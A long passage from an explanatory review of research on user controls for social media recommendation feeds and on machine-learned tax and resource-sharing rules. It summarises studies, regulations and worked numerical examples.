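The accounts were also much more consistent than people are. They marked every video that the researchers' software recognised as on topic, never liked or shared anything, and had no other interests that the feed could turn to instead. A person who pressed the button only occasionally might see a smaller effect, while one who also started watching something new might see a larger one. Kaplan and colleagues say that their results don't contradict users who find the button useless, because a measurable reduction may still be much smaller than a user expected.

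An older language model identified each video's topic from its description and hashtags. In a check against human judgements, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true shares of cooking were probably somewhat higher. This shouldn't affect the comparison between accounts much, because the same model classified all the videos.

### Real people on YouTube

An earlier study of real users found much weaker effects. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the user's group, or nothing if the user was in a control group.

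Mozilla then checked how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. People judged the similarity of a sample of video pairs, and a model trained on their judgements classified the rest.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

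YouTube's most effective option blocks a source, which the system can identify exactly. "Not interested" requires the system to infer what the user objected to, and it prevented only about one in nine unwanted recommendations.

Mozilla looked at whether similar videos appeared after a rejection, while Kaplan and colleagues measured a topic's share of the whole feed, so the two studies don't show that TikTok's button is eight times as good as YouTube's. Mozilla's volunteers also used the button when they felt like it and went on watching as usual, and YouTube may have changed its system since 2022. Still, the studies suggest that a button can work well for someone who presses it every time but disappoint someone who presses it now and then.

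### Placebos and workarounds

If people can't easily tell whether a control works, just having it may reassure them. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this with an experimental social media feed whose settings either worked or changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked.

When the feed didn't do what they expected, participants often blamed themselves, even when the settings were random. A platform with a faulty control might therefore receive few complaints about it. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that people were happier to use a forecasting model if they could adjust it slightly, but in that experiment the adjustments did change the forecasts.

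Vaccaro and colleagues also asked how people managed their real feeds. Using the official settings made little difference to their satisfaction. Many relied on improvised methods instead, such as scrolling quickly past posts they didn't want. Some people in Mozilla's study logged out or created new accounts to get different recommendations.

These workarounds make some sense, since a ranking system that learns from behaviour will respond to a change in behaviour. The TikTok audit found that skipping videos on a topic reduces how often it appears. But skipping takes constant attention, and people have to avoid watching anything out of curiosity, even a video they disapprove of. Starting a new account removes the useful inferences along with the unwanted ones.

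### Why platforms don't simply obey

Companies say they treat a user's request as one signal among many partly because explicit signals are rare. Meta wrote that likes and other interactions produce billions of examples, while the buttons provide far fewer. A feed that relied only on instructions would have very little information about most of its users, many of whom never open the settings.

Interests also change. Meta presented Dear Algo as a way to follow a live basketball game or avoid spoilers, and few people would want either request to last for a year. If an instruction expires, they don't have to cancel it. TikTok has gone further, telling people that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

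Another reason, according to YouTube's response to Mozilla's study, is that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable concern about political news, but it hardly applies to someone who wants to stop seeing videos about gambling or dieting.

Topics are also hard to define. If a user removes "cooking", it's unclear whether the system should hide a travel video with a scene in a restaurant. A strict filter would have to make that kind of decision for every post, and would hide some posts it should show and show some it should hide. Lowering a post's score instead of hiding it does less damage when the system is wrong.

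Companies also have a commercial interest in following users' behaviour. PPC Land reports that improvements to Meta's recommendations increased time spent on Facebook by 5 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. If a user asks for less of something but keeps watching it, obeying the request may reduce the time they spend in the app. Mosseri argues that giving people more control is good for Instagram's business, which may be true if it keeps them from leaving. Outsiders can check how the company resolves such conflicts only by measuring what happens to the feed.

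### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems and any ways users can influence those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to choose and change the order without searching through menus.

Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, which here means using personal data to predict what the user likes. A feed of the newest posts could meet this requirement.

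Article 27 mainly helps people understand how a ranking system works in general, and Article 38 lets them turn personalisation off. Someone who likes their feed except for the dieting videos needs a more selective control. Trattner points out that the law also lacks a general right to reset a feed.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are more demanding. They recommend that resets be complete and permanent, and that users' feedback have quick, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their legal duties to protect children. It is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalisation.

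### Should a removal last until the user changes it?

Trattner, who studies news recommendation, argues that platforms should distinguish between training a profile through behaviour and correcting it on purpose. He describes someone who spends two weeks looking up a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend's test results are good, but the person's feed may keep returning to the illness. They watched videos about it out of worry, and a platform can't reliably tell worry from enjoyment by watch time.

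Resetting the whole feed would solve this at the cost of every other preference, and Instagram's reset starts learning from behaviour again straight away. Trattner proposes three requirements instead:

- An explicit pause or removal should stay in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it.
- Users should be able to suspend one inferred interest and keep the rest.
- Platforms should explain how they will choose recommendations afterwards.

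He would still let the effect of softer requests, such as "show less", change with the user's behaviour, as long as the user knows this. Removing a subject also shouldn't affect accounts the user follows or stop the user from searching for it. This answers much of the platforms' case, because people could still make temporary requests and the system could still learn new interests.

The remaining disagreement is over what it means when someone removes a topic and then watches it again. Someone who removed cooking videos may have since taken up cooking, while someone who removed betting videos because they were losing money may have had a brief lapse. The recorded behaviour is the same in both cases. If the removal holds, the cook has to undo it in the settings, which takes a minute if the setting is easy to find. If watching again cancels the removal, the gambler gets more betting videos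 when they are least able to resist them. The second mistake is much worse, which is a good reason to let explicit removals stand.

Even if a request to remove a topic lasted, some posts would still get through. A platform that recognised cooking videos only as well as the model in the TikTok audit did would miss about one in five, although it should do better because it can analyse the video itself. The user could not tell whether the system had missed a post or dropped the request. Trattner suggests that the app should show how it interpreted a request and let the user correct it, which would at least let the user see whether the request was still in place.

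He also wants tests that follow a correction over time, to see whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Cloned accounts could provide that baseline. One clone would remove the topic and another would not, and both would then occasionally watch the same videos about it for several months. But Kaplan and colleagues had to work out how TikTok's app packages and signs its data before they could clone accounts, and TikTok could break the method by changing the app.

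## What happens when people can see and write the rules of their own feed?

The controls on large platforms send requests to a ranking system whose rules users can't see. Researchers have built feeds that show some of their rules and let users change them. In small studies, people often got more of what they asked for and liked the result. But writing rules takes work, many people don't know what to ask for, and a feed based on instructions can become as narrow as one based on clicks.

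### Sliders for political news

A filter bubble is a feed that mostly shows people news they already agree with. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when they can see and adjust how a news recommender has classified them. They ran the experiment in late 2021, with a much simpler recommender than large platforms use.

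Participants first answered questions about 11 topics, such as taxes and immigration, which gave the system a starting estimate of their interests and political leanings. Each news article had a rating from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative). The system scored articles with the formula

s = λ × L + (1 − λ) × (T + P) / 2

L is the predicted probability that the person will vote for the article, based on its words. T is the match between the article's topic and the person's interests, and P is the match between its political stance and theirs. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.4, so L counted for 40 per cent and T and P together for 60 per cent. Both matches use cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers and gives 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

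Suppose there are only two topics, taxes and immigration. A user's interest is 3 in taxes and 4 in immigration, and their stances are −1.5 and −2, both liberal. For a conservative article about taxes, T is 3/5 = 0.6 and P is −1.5/2.5 = −0.6. These cancel out, so if L is 0.7, the score is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If the user changes their stance on taxes to +1.5, P becomes 0.6 and the score rises to 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The same change lowers the score of a liberal article about taxes with an L of 0.8 from 0.68 to 0.32.

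The sliders in the experiment showed the average stance and the share of each topic among the 200 top-ranked articles. When a user moved one, the program searched for values of these numbers that would produce the requested result. This avoids the problem with the delivery robot's risk slider, which can move without changing the route. But a user who set taxes to the centre couldn't specify whether that meant articles from both sides or only centrist ones.

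The 102 participants, all US voters, each voted up or down on 30 articles in about an hour. Half could only vote. The other half also had the sliders and were taken to the slider page after every five articles. The table shows the change in how extreme the top 200 articles were, measured as their average distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Change with votes only |
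|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| High | −0.40 | −0.01 |

People with sliders who started with many extreme articles moved away from them, while those who started near the centre moved somewhat towards them. Each cell of the table represents only about 17 people, and none of the differences between the groups would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

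Political diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. The scale runs from 0, where every article has the same rating, to 1, where all five ratings are equally common. The paper's abstract presents this loss as a trade-off for moving to the centre, but people who only voted lost diversity too. Less extreme news can be less diverse. For example, a selection spread evenly over the five ratings has an extremeness of 1.2 and a diversity of 1, while a selection of purely centrist articles scores 0 on both.

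The abstract also reports that the enhanced system helped people realise they were in a filter bubble. People with sliders agreed more strongly that they had learned how news recommenders work, but both groups were about equally convinced that they had seen diverse views. Only people without sliders changed their minds, after seeing a chart of the political ratings of the articles they had received. A simple chart may therefore reveal a filter bubble at least as well as sliders do. People with sliders also enjoyed the system less, perhaps because it took more effort or led them to articles they disliked.

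### Writing rules on Bluesky

On most social networks, only the company can change how the feed ranks posts. Bluesky, a network similar to X, lets anyone publish a custom feed, which is a program that selects and orders posts. Other users can add it to their app. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. But *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that few people ever build one. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze let people build feeds without programming, but they still have to describe what they want with keywords and filters.

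Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Pilot*, put such rules inside the feed itself. A user can click a word or an author in a post and turn it into a filter, which includes or excludes posts, or into a weight, which moves them up or down. Pilot can then rank posts by

priority = W − g × ln(2 + age)

W is the sum of the weights that a post matches, age is in hours, and g sets how quickly posts sink as they get older. The user chooses g from three settings. Suppose the user gives posts about chess a weight of +2. The formula determines how long a chess post stays ahead of a brand-new post that matches nothing:

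| Setting | g | Time a chess post stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh first | 2.8 | About 2 hours |
| Balanced | 1.8 | About 4 hours |
| Timeless | 0.5 | About 4½ days |

The same weight of +2 can therefore have very different effects, which may help explain why participants found weights hard to judge. One participant complained that setting them was random. Another missed them when they were gone, because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of the right word.

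Seven people tried the first version. They used filters for things they were sure about and weights for milder preferences. Their main difficulty was that keywords match words rather than meanings. One person who wanted less political content couldn't find keywords that captured it, so they lowered the priority of certain authors instead.

A later version of Pilot uses a language model to label posts by topic and turn requests in ordinary language into proposed rules. The user decides which rules to accept, and the language model never ranks posts. Pilot records the effect of every rule as it calculates the ranking, so its explanations describe the real calculation. An explanation can still mislead if the language model has mislabeled the post's topic.

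Ten people compared three versions of this system:

| Version | Trusted it to interpret their requests | Said the controls got in the way of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons on each post | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Also filters, requests in words and a visible list of rules | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Also topic labels, weights, explanations and a history of changes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The buttons let people react to a post but not explain why. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. In the full version, people could click the part of a post they meant. The middle version showed people their rules but not how the rules had changed the feed, so they had to scroll and guess. Four people found a less capable version more demanding than a more capable one because mistakes were harder to fix.

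These were first impressions from short sessions, and everyone tried the buttons first. Goyal and colleagues also chose the sources of posts in advance, which saved participants part of the work of building a feed.

### Describing a feed in words

In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), a Bluesky user starts by describing the feed they want. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of instructions about what to include or limit. The user can edit both, and chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

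The language model then reads each post and scores it from 0 to 10 against the instructions. Bonsai removes posts that score 0 and orders the rest by combining their rankings for relevance, recency and popularity. This can handle distinctions that keywords miss, such as showing researchers' posts about their work but not their posts about politics. However, users can read the instructions but cannot check how the language model applies them. Seven people examined posts from 14 of the feeds and judged 70 per cent relevant and 16 per cent irrelevant. They said another 7 per cent should have been excluded.

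Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Some enjoyed liking or replying to a post without worrying about how that would affect their feed. Participants could usually connect a post to one of their instructions, but had trouble telling which source the post came from.

Bonsai also accepted requests it couldn't fulfil. One participant asked for posts by people who lived nearby and by accounts that their contacts followed. The system had no location data and couldn't suggest accounts through contacts, but it produced a feed anyway. The participant found the feed overwhelming and built another one about print media and zines, which worked better.

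### Adjusting the feed while someone watches

Pilot and Bonsai replace the platform's ranking, whereas Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, is meant to steer it. The user writes a title, such as "scientific fun facts", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into an editable list of subjects. Compass compares upcoming videos with this list, prompts the user about borderline cases, and uses the answers to update the list.

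If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. This converts an explicit signal into the implicit signals that YouTube's ranking already uses. If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference, and shows a brief notice whenever it makes a change.

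Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days. Eight had the full system. The other seven could write preferences and restart the adjustment by hand, but the system didn't prompt them or monitor their feed.

| | Full Compass | Without prompts or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
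| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

All three differences were significant. One person in the second group forgot that the system existed. The two versions did not differ significantly on content people wanted to avoid, which both filtered out.

The comparison can't separate the effects of the prompts and the automatic adjustments, though Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the adjustments. The participants came from a university, and a group of seven or eight is small. Compass also works only as long as YouTube treats its simulated viewing as real.

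### Not knowing which setting to change

One objection to all these tools is that people often can't say what they want. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of recommendation feeds. All 12 sometimes found their feeds repetitive, and nine had wanted something different but couldn't say what. Xie and Qi write that controls are useless to people who don't know which one to adjust.

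Even people with a topic in mind leave out details that matter to them. Popowski and colleagues call this the articulation gap. Someone may ask for unbiased news without considering whether it should include foreign news or how much background each post should give.

Their solution is to have a language model interview the user about the feed's purpose, its topics and what makes a good post. In a study, 400 people each wrote a description of a feed. The model then interviewed half of them, while the other half wrote a second description with written advice on the same points. Each person compared the two feeds that resulted. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed the interview produced and 29 per cent preferred their first one. Those who had only the advice were split almost evenly.

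Being asked questions therefore seems to help more than reading a list of things to consider. But the interview also produced a long specification, written by a language model, with examples of posts that deserved high and low scores. That format suited the language model that ranked the posts, so some of the improvement may have come from the format rather than from people learning what they wanted.

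Xie and Qi, of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, built Red-Rec for people who can't yet name a topic they want to see. It first describes the user's feed, for example as 75 per cent food and fashion, and may mention that the user tends to pause on travel posts. It then offers a few options, such as more travel, less food or a surprise. After at most one further question, it replaces 20 to 30 per cent of the posts at each refresh.

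In a laboratory study with 28 people, half used Red-Rec and half used a chatbot that ran on the same language model and responded only after they wrote something.

| | Red-Rec | Chatbot that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Categories explored in 15 minutes | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Perceived effort (out of 7) | 2.74 | 4.52 |
| Median number of characters typed | 0 | 73 |
| Perceived control (out of 7) | 5.14 | 4.89 |

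Only half of the people whose chatbot waited for them to begin opened it in the first five minutes. Perceived control did not differ significantly between conditions, so letting the system begin didn't seem to make people feel less in charge.

The test suited Red-Rec, because the researchers had filled about 80 per cent of each feed with two or three categories and then invited people to change it. People may also explore more categories without finding what they want. Those who can't say what they want may accept any reasonable suggestion, which gives influence to whoever writes the options. A platform could offer only the directions most likely to keep people scrolling, and users might still feel in control.

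### The work of maintaining a feed

People differ in how much work they will do for a better feed. Among Bonsai's 15 participants, four kept refining their feeds and found it worthwhile. Five were satisfied with their first feed and hardly edited it. The other six were disappointed and either stopped using their feed or built a new one. A participant in the Pilot study said they would close the tab and open Reddit if social media began to feel like work.

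Controls that are quick to use can create more work later. As old rules pile up, some conflict with each other or no longer fit what the user wants, which Goyal and colleagues call preference debt. One participant expected to mess up their own feed with the buttons and then return every few days to fix it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that systems should point out contradictions and let temporary preferences expire. Letting them expire needn't conflict with Trattner's proposal that an explicit removal should last until the user changes it, if the user decides which rules are temporary.

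Large platforms are unlikely to copy Bonsai directly, because having a language model read every post is slow and expensive. El Malki and colleagues also warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while its feed works as before.

### Does an obedient feed serve its user?

The main argument for written rules is that people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want on reflection. Someone may watch every video about a celebrity's divorce and still wish they had spent the evening learning about astronomy. A feed based on watch time will show them more about the divorce, but with written rules they can ask for astronomy instead.

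But instructions aren't always well considered either. They may reflect a passing mood, and people's goals change. Barua and colleagues argue that considered preferences develop gradually, which is why Compass keeps asking users about theirs. Compass users described browsing with more purpose, but they did not rate their scrolling as significantly more purposeful or their time as significantly better spent than the comparison group did. Their preferences were mostly about topics rather than habits such as watching for too long. One participant said that Compass "still gives you that nice dopamine rush of finding something good", so a better-matched feed could also be harder to stop using. Nobody in the Bonsai or Compass studies used the system for more than 25 days, so the studies can't show whether people would stand by their rules a year later.

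A feed that follows its user's rules may also leave out things the user would benefit from seeing. Some of Bonsai's participants worried about creating an echo chamber, though others discovered newspapers and accounts they would not otherwise have found. In the second Pilot study, six of the ten participants wanted more variety, balance or novelty, but none of the controls let them ask for it directly.

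Weights on individual posts can't easily provide variety, because variety depends on the other posts in the feed. Suppose every cooking post scores 6 and every science post scores 5. Sorting by score puts all the cooking posts first, and raising the weight on science by 2 puts all the science posts first. To get a mixture, the user needs a rule about the whole feed, such as a limit on the share of posts from any one topic. One participant wanted "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me". A feed could reserve one post in ten for subjects outside the user's rules and let the user change that share.

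## How can the people governed by a learned tax or sharing rule understand and change it?

People can change the rules of their own Bluesky feed without affecting anyone else's, but a tax schedule applies to everyone. If each taxpayer had a slider for the top rate, moving one would change what all the others pay and receive. A tool can show people the effects of such a rule and let them test alternatives, but they also need a procedure, such as a vote, for deciding which version will govern them all. Researchers have trained tax rules in simulated economies and sharing rules in online games played for real money. The players voted for rules they had experienced but that nobody had explained to them.

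### Learning a tax schedule from simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a simulated economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and earn coins by building houses. Skilled workers earn more for each house. A learned policy acts as the government and sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every simulated year. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

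Learning takes place at two levels. Each worker learns to earn coins without working too hard, while the government learns to raise a score for the whole economy. One version of the score is

score = equality × productivity

Productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all workers have the same amount. An economy with an income of 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.5 scores 500. One with 900 coins and an equality of 0.6 scores 540, so the government would give up 100 coins of income for that increase in equality.

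The government and the workers can disrupt each other's learning, because every change in taxes changes which actions benefit the workers most. Workers who face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may learn to stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced a penalty for effort and then taxes, and exposed the workers to many random tax schedules before the government began to learn.

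In a simple economy where economists know the best tax schedule, the method found nearly the same one. In the trading economy with four workers, it scored 12 per cent higher than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The learned schedule was unusual in setting the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on income just below and just above that range.

A worker could read the seven rates and calculate their own tax, but they could easily misjudge how a change would affect them. When the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins went up, the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither earned enough to pay it. The most skilled worker did pay it and responded by buying less wood and stone, which lowered the price and the amount the others could sell. A tax calculator that assumed everyone would behave as before would have shown no effect on the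 least skilled workers.

The workers also learned to reduce their taxes by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on income between 40 and 80 coins and zero on everything else. Someone who earns 80 coins in each of two years pays 40 in total, while someone who earns 160 in one year and nothing in the next pays 20. A useful what-if tool would therefore have to simulate how people respond to a new rate.

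Zheng and colleagues write that their economies are too complex for anyone to explain the learned tax schedules intuitively. They also found that simpler schedules scored lower, so making taxes easier to explain may make them perform worse. They don't consider the schedules ready for use.

### Reading the weights of a pandemic rule

A learned rule can be easier to inspect if its designers limit its form. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, trained rules that set restrictions in US states during a simulated pandemic. A table of weights shows which levels of restriction each input, such as infections or vaccinations, makes more likely.

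The weights showed that the rule tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as more people were vaccinated. The rule also relaxed restrictions simply because time had passed. Trott and colleagues point out that a designer who noticed this could make the rule rely less on the date, or not at all.

Even a readable rule depends on an objective that someone has to choose. Here it was

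score = α × health + (1 − α) × economy

By default, Trott and colleagues set α to the value at which governments' real decisions scored highest. When they made health four times as important relative to the economy for the federal government, its simulated payments to citizens rose from an average of $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. Citizens would probably want a say in the size of these payments, which the table of weights doesn't show.

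### A sharing rule trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trained a rule to win people's votes instead of maximizing a score chosen by the researchers. In each round of its investment game, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group.

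The researchers compared the learned rule with three familiar ones. An equal split ignores what people contributed. Paying by amount returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed. Paying by effort divides the fund according to the share of their allowance that each player contributed. In this invented round, the players contribute 15 coins, so the fund is worth 24:

| Player | Allowance | Contribution | Equal split | Paid by amount | Paid by effort |
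|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 8 |

Ana does best if the rule pays by amount, Ben does best with an equal split, and Cara and Dev do best if it pays by effort. The rule also affects how much they contribute in later rounds. With an equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and in the experiments contributions fell from round to round. When the rule paid by effort, poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richer player did not contribute more over time.

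Koster and colleagues developed their rule in four steps, which they repeated as new data came in:

1. They collected records of about 4,000 people playing earlier versions of the game.
2. They trained simulated players to imitate those people's contributions.
3. They trained a neural network to divide the fund in a way that would win the simulated players' votes against a rival rule.
4. They had new people play ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then vote for the one they wanted to play again.

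The simulated players needed a way to vote. In earlier games, the best predictor of people's votes had been their relative payout, which is what they received from the fund divided by their allowance. When the rule pays by effort, Ana's relative payout in the table is 0.4 and Cara's is 2. A simulated player chose rule 1 over rule 2 with probability

P(rule 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R₁ − R₂)))

R₁ and R₂ are the player's total relative payouts over ten rounds under each rule. If the totals are equal, the player has a 50 per cent chance of voting for either rule, and a lead of 1 raises the chance of voting for the higher-paying rule to 80 per cent. The network therefore learned to win votes from players who cared only about their own payouts.

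Real players preferred the learned rule to every alternative:

| Alternative | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| Paid by amount | 60.8% |
| Paid by effort | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule lost its lead over the rule that paid players by effort when the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins. In those groups, the learned rule won 47.4 per cent of the votes, which was not reliably different from half.

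When allowances were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, so favoring the poorer players was not a sure way to win three of the four votes.

The referees were 61 former players who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of a small allowance. But the referees had only a few practice games, while the network had trained on millions of simulated ones, so the result doesn't show that people with more practice would do worse than the network.

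### Working out what the rule does

The network had no memory, so it divided the fund using only the current round's allowances and contributions. Koster and colleagues could therefore test every combination of contributions and plot how much of the fund went to the richer player. They concluded that the rule broadly pays players according to effort, but returns almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half of their allowance.

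That description is short enough for any player to remember, but it leaves some payouts uncertain. Ana and Ben each contributed exactly half, so they can't tell from it whether to expect about 4 coins each or almost none. If they got nothing, Cara and Dev would get 12 coins each instead of 8.

The plot also averages the contributions of the three poorer players, so it doesn't distinguish a round in which they contribute 4, 4 and 1 coins from one in which they contribute 3 each, although the network might. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues explain this averaging but give no figure for how closely their description matches the network's payouts. They could measure this by turning the description into a formula and comparing its payouts with the network's over many rounds. They could also let people vote between the two. If the formula did as well as the network, there would be little reason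 to use the network.

A second experiment suggests that the description captures something real. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule for the same game without using any rival rule designed by researchers. Groups played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only because people behaved differently in them, but these differences were enough for the network to learn what kinds of games people liked. After seven rounds of collecting data and retraining, with 1,656 participants, the network had arrived at a similar rule.

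Balaguer and colleagues describe the result as a threshold below which players get nothing back. The threshold became stricter during training. In one situation where the richer player contributed nothing, that player's share of the fund fell from about 17 per cent after the fourth round of training to 6.1 per cent after the seventh. In a final test, the rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes against paying by effort, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Balaguer and colleagues say they could not have analysed the rule this way if the network had had a memory.

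### Does a vote show that people understand the rule?

Voting for a rule takes much less understanding than explaining it. Players saw what everyone contributed and received in each round but had to work out the rule themselves. Cara can tell that 8 coins are better than 6.4 without realising that her payout depends on her effort.

The voting data suggest that many people judged the rules this way. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, relative payout was the only measure that predicted votes against all four rival rules. Players also answered questions about the two rules after voting. Their votes depended most on which rule they thought would make them better off, although their views on fairness and cooperation also mattered.

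Players' impressions of a rule's clarity are not a good test either. Players tended to choose the learned rule as the "more transparent or predictable" one even when the alternative was an equal split, which is about as predictable as a rule can be. Some may have chosen it because they liked it.

In a better test, players would see a new set of contributions and predict the payouts. They could also predict what Ben would have received if he had contributed one more coin. Players may not learn enough from ten rounds of play to answer these questions. If all four always contribute most of their allowance, none of them will see how harshly the rule treats someone who doesn't. A what-if tool, in which players enter any four contributions and see the payouts, would let them find out before they vote.

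The votes are still evidence of what people prefer, because players earned real money and their votes affected which rule they got in the final rounds. People can also have good reasons to choose a rule by its results, as they do with many taxes they couldn't calculate themselves. But approval based on ten rounds is weak evidence about situations that did not come up in them. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would have behaved differently if someone had explained the rules in words.

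### Voting on goals instead of rules

People might find it easier to vote on what a rule should achieve than on the rule itself. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose Social Environment Design, a framework in which participants vote on an objective and a learned policy then designs rules to pursue it. Participants vote again after living under the rules for a while.

Their example is a simulated orchard where apples never grow back in an area that the pickers have stripped bare. The government taxes the apples people collect and shares them out, using the objective

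score = η × total apples + (1 − η) × apples of the person with the fewest

The vote sets η, a number between 0 and 1. The government scores each tax schedule by multiplying the total harvest by η and the poorest person's share by 1 − η, then adding the two. If one schedule would produce 40 apples and leave the poorest person with 4, and another would produce 30 and leave the poorest with 7, they tie when 40η + 4(1 − η) = 30η + 7(1 − η), which gives η = 3/13, or about 0.23. Above that value the government chooses the first schedule, so a vote that raised η from 0.3 to 0.9 would have no effect, just as a small move of the delivery robot's risk slider can have none.

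The method of counting votes also affects the outcome. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, η is an average over all the simulated participants. If three people want 0 and one wants 1, the average is 0.25, and the government chooses the larger harvest against the wishes of three of the four. Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the fourth person really wanted 0.6, an honest answer would give an average of 0.15 and the smaller harvest, but answering 1 would get the larger one.

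Zhang and colleagues leave open how to get people to answer honestly. Their framework allows other ways of counting votes, which they say could help protect minorities. They present the framework as a research agenda and report no experimental results.

### Seeing the trade-offs and combining priorities

An interface can help people see what they would give up before they choose an objective. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) tested such an interface for models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. As with a tax rule, a single model applies to everyone. The researchers trained models that balanced accuracy and fairness differently, and let people explore and compare them.

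A model's unfairness was the larger of two differences between Black and white defendants: the difference in how many it wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend, and the difference in how many it wrongly labelled as unlikely to. Reducing this measure from 158 people to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or almost three extra errors for each one-person reduction.

In a large online experiment, the interface significantly improved non-experts' understanding of such trade-offs, but they still chose very different models. Almost half also changed how much they trusted prediction algorithms, some trusting them more and others less. This mix may be a good sign, since a tool that only raised trust would be persuading people more than informing them.

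The interface was meant for designers and users such as judges, not specifically for defendants. *Orbit* (2024) likewise helps people who design ranking systems with several objectives. Of those who used it, 91 per cent said the trade-offs were easy to understand, compared with 50 per cent of those without it. These are the participants' own ratings, but people with the tool also mentioned trade-offs more often while they worked (28 times, compared with 15).

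Designers can give the people affected by a rule a say in it by asking each of them about their priorities and combining the answers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* for a service that distributes donated food. Participants built and compared models of their own priorities, and a voting method then combined the models. Each person can inspect and correct the model used to cast their vote without controlling anyone else's.

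Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned social and economic rules, mention the Borda count as one way to combine such priorities. With three options, each voter's favourite gets 2 points, their second choice gets 1 and their last choice gets 0. Suppose five people's models rank three charities that could receive a delivery of bread:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
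|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Shelter | School | Food bank |
| Two people | School | Food bank | Shelter |

The shelter gets 6 points, the school 7 and the food bank 2, so the bread goes to the school. A majority preferred the shelter, but nobody ranked the school last. Before they build their models, the people involved should decide whether this is a fair compromise or a defeat for the majority.

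### Simulated people and real ones

Designers train most of these rules on simulated people, who may behave differently from the people the rules will govern. Tacchetti and colleagues note that designers need good models of people to find a good rule, but can't observe how people behave under that rule until they have found it.

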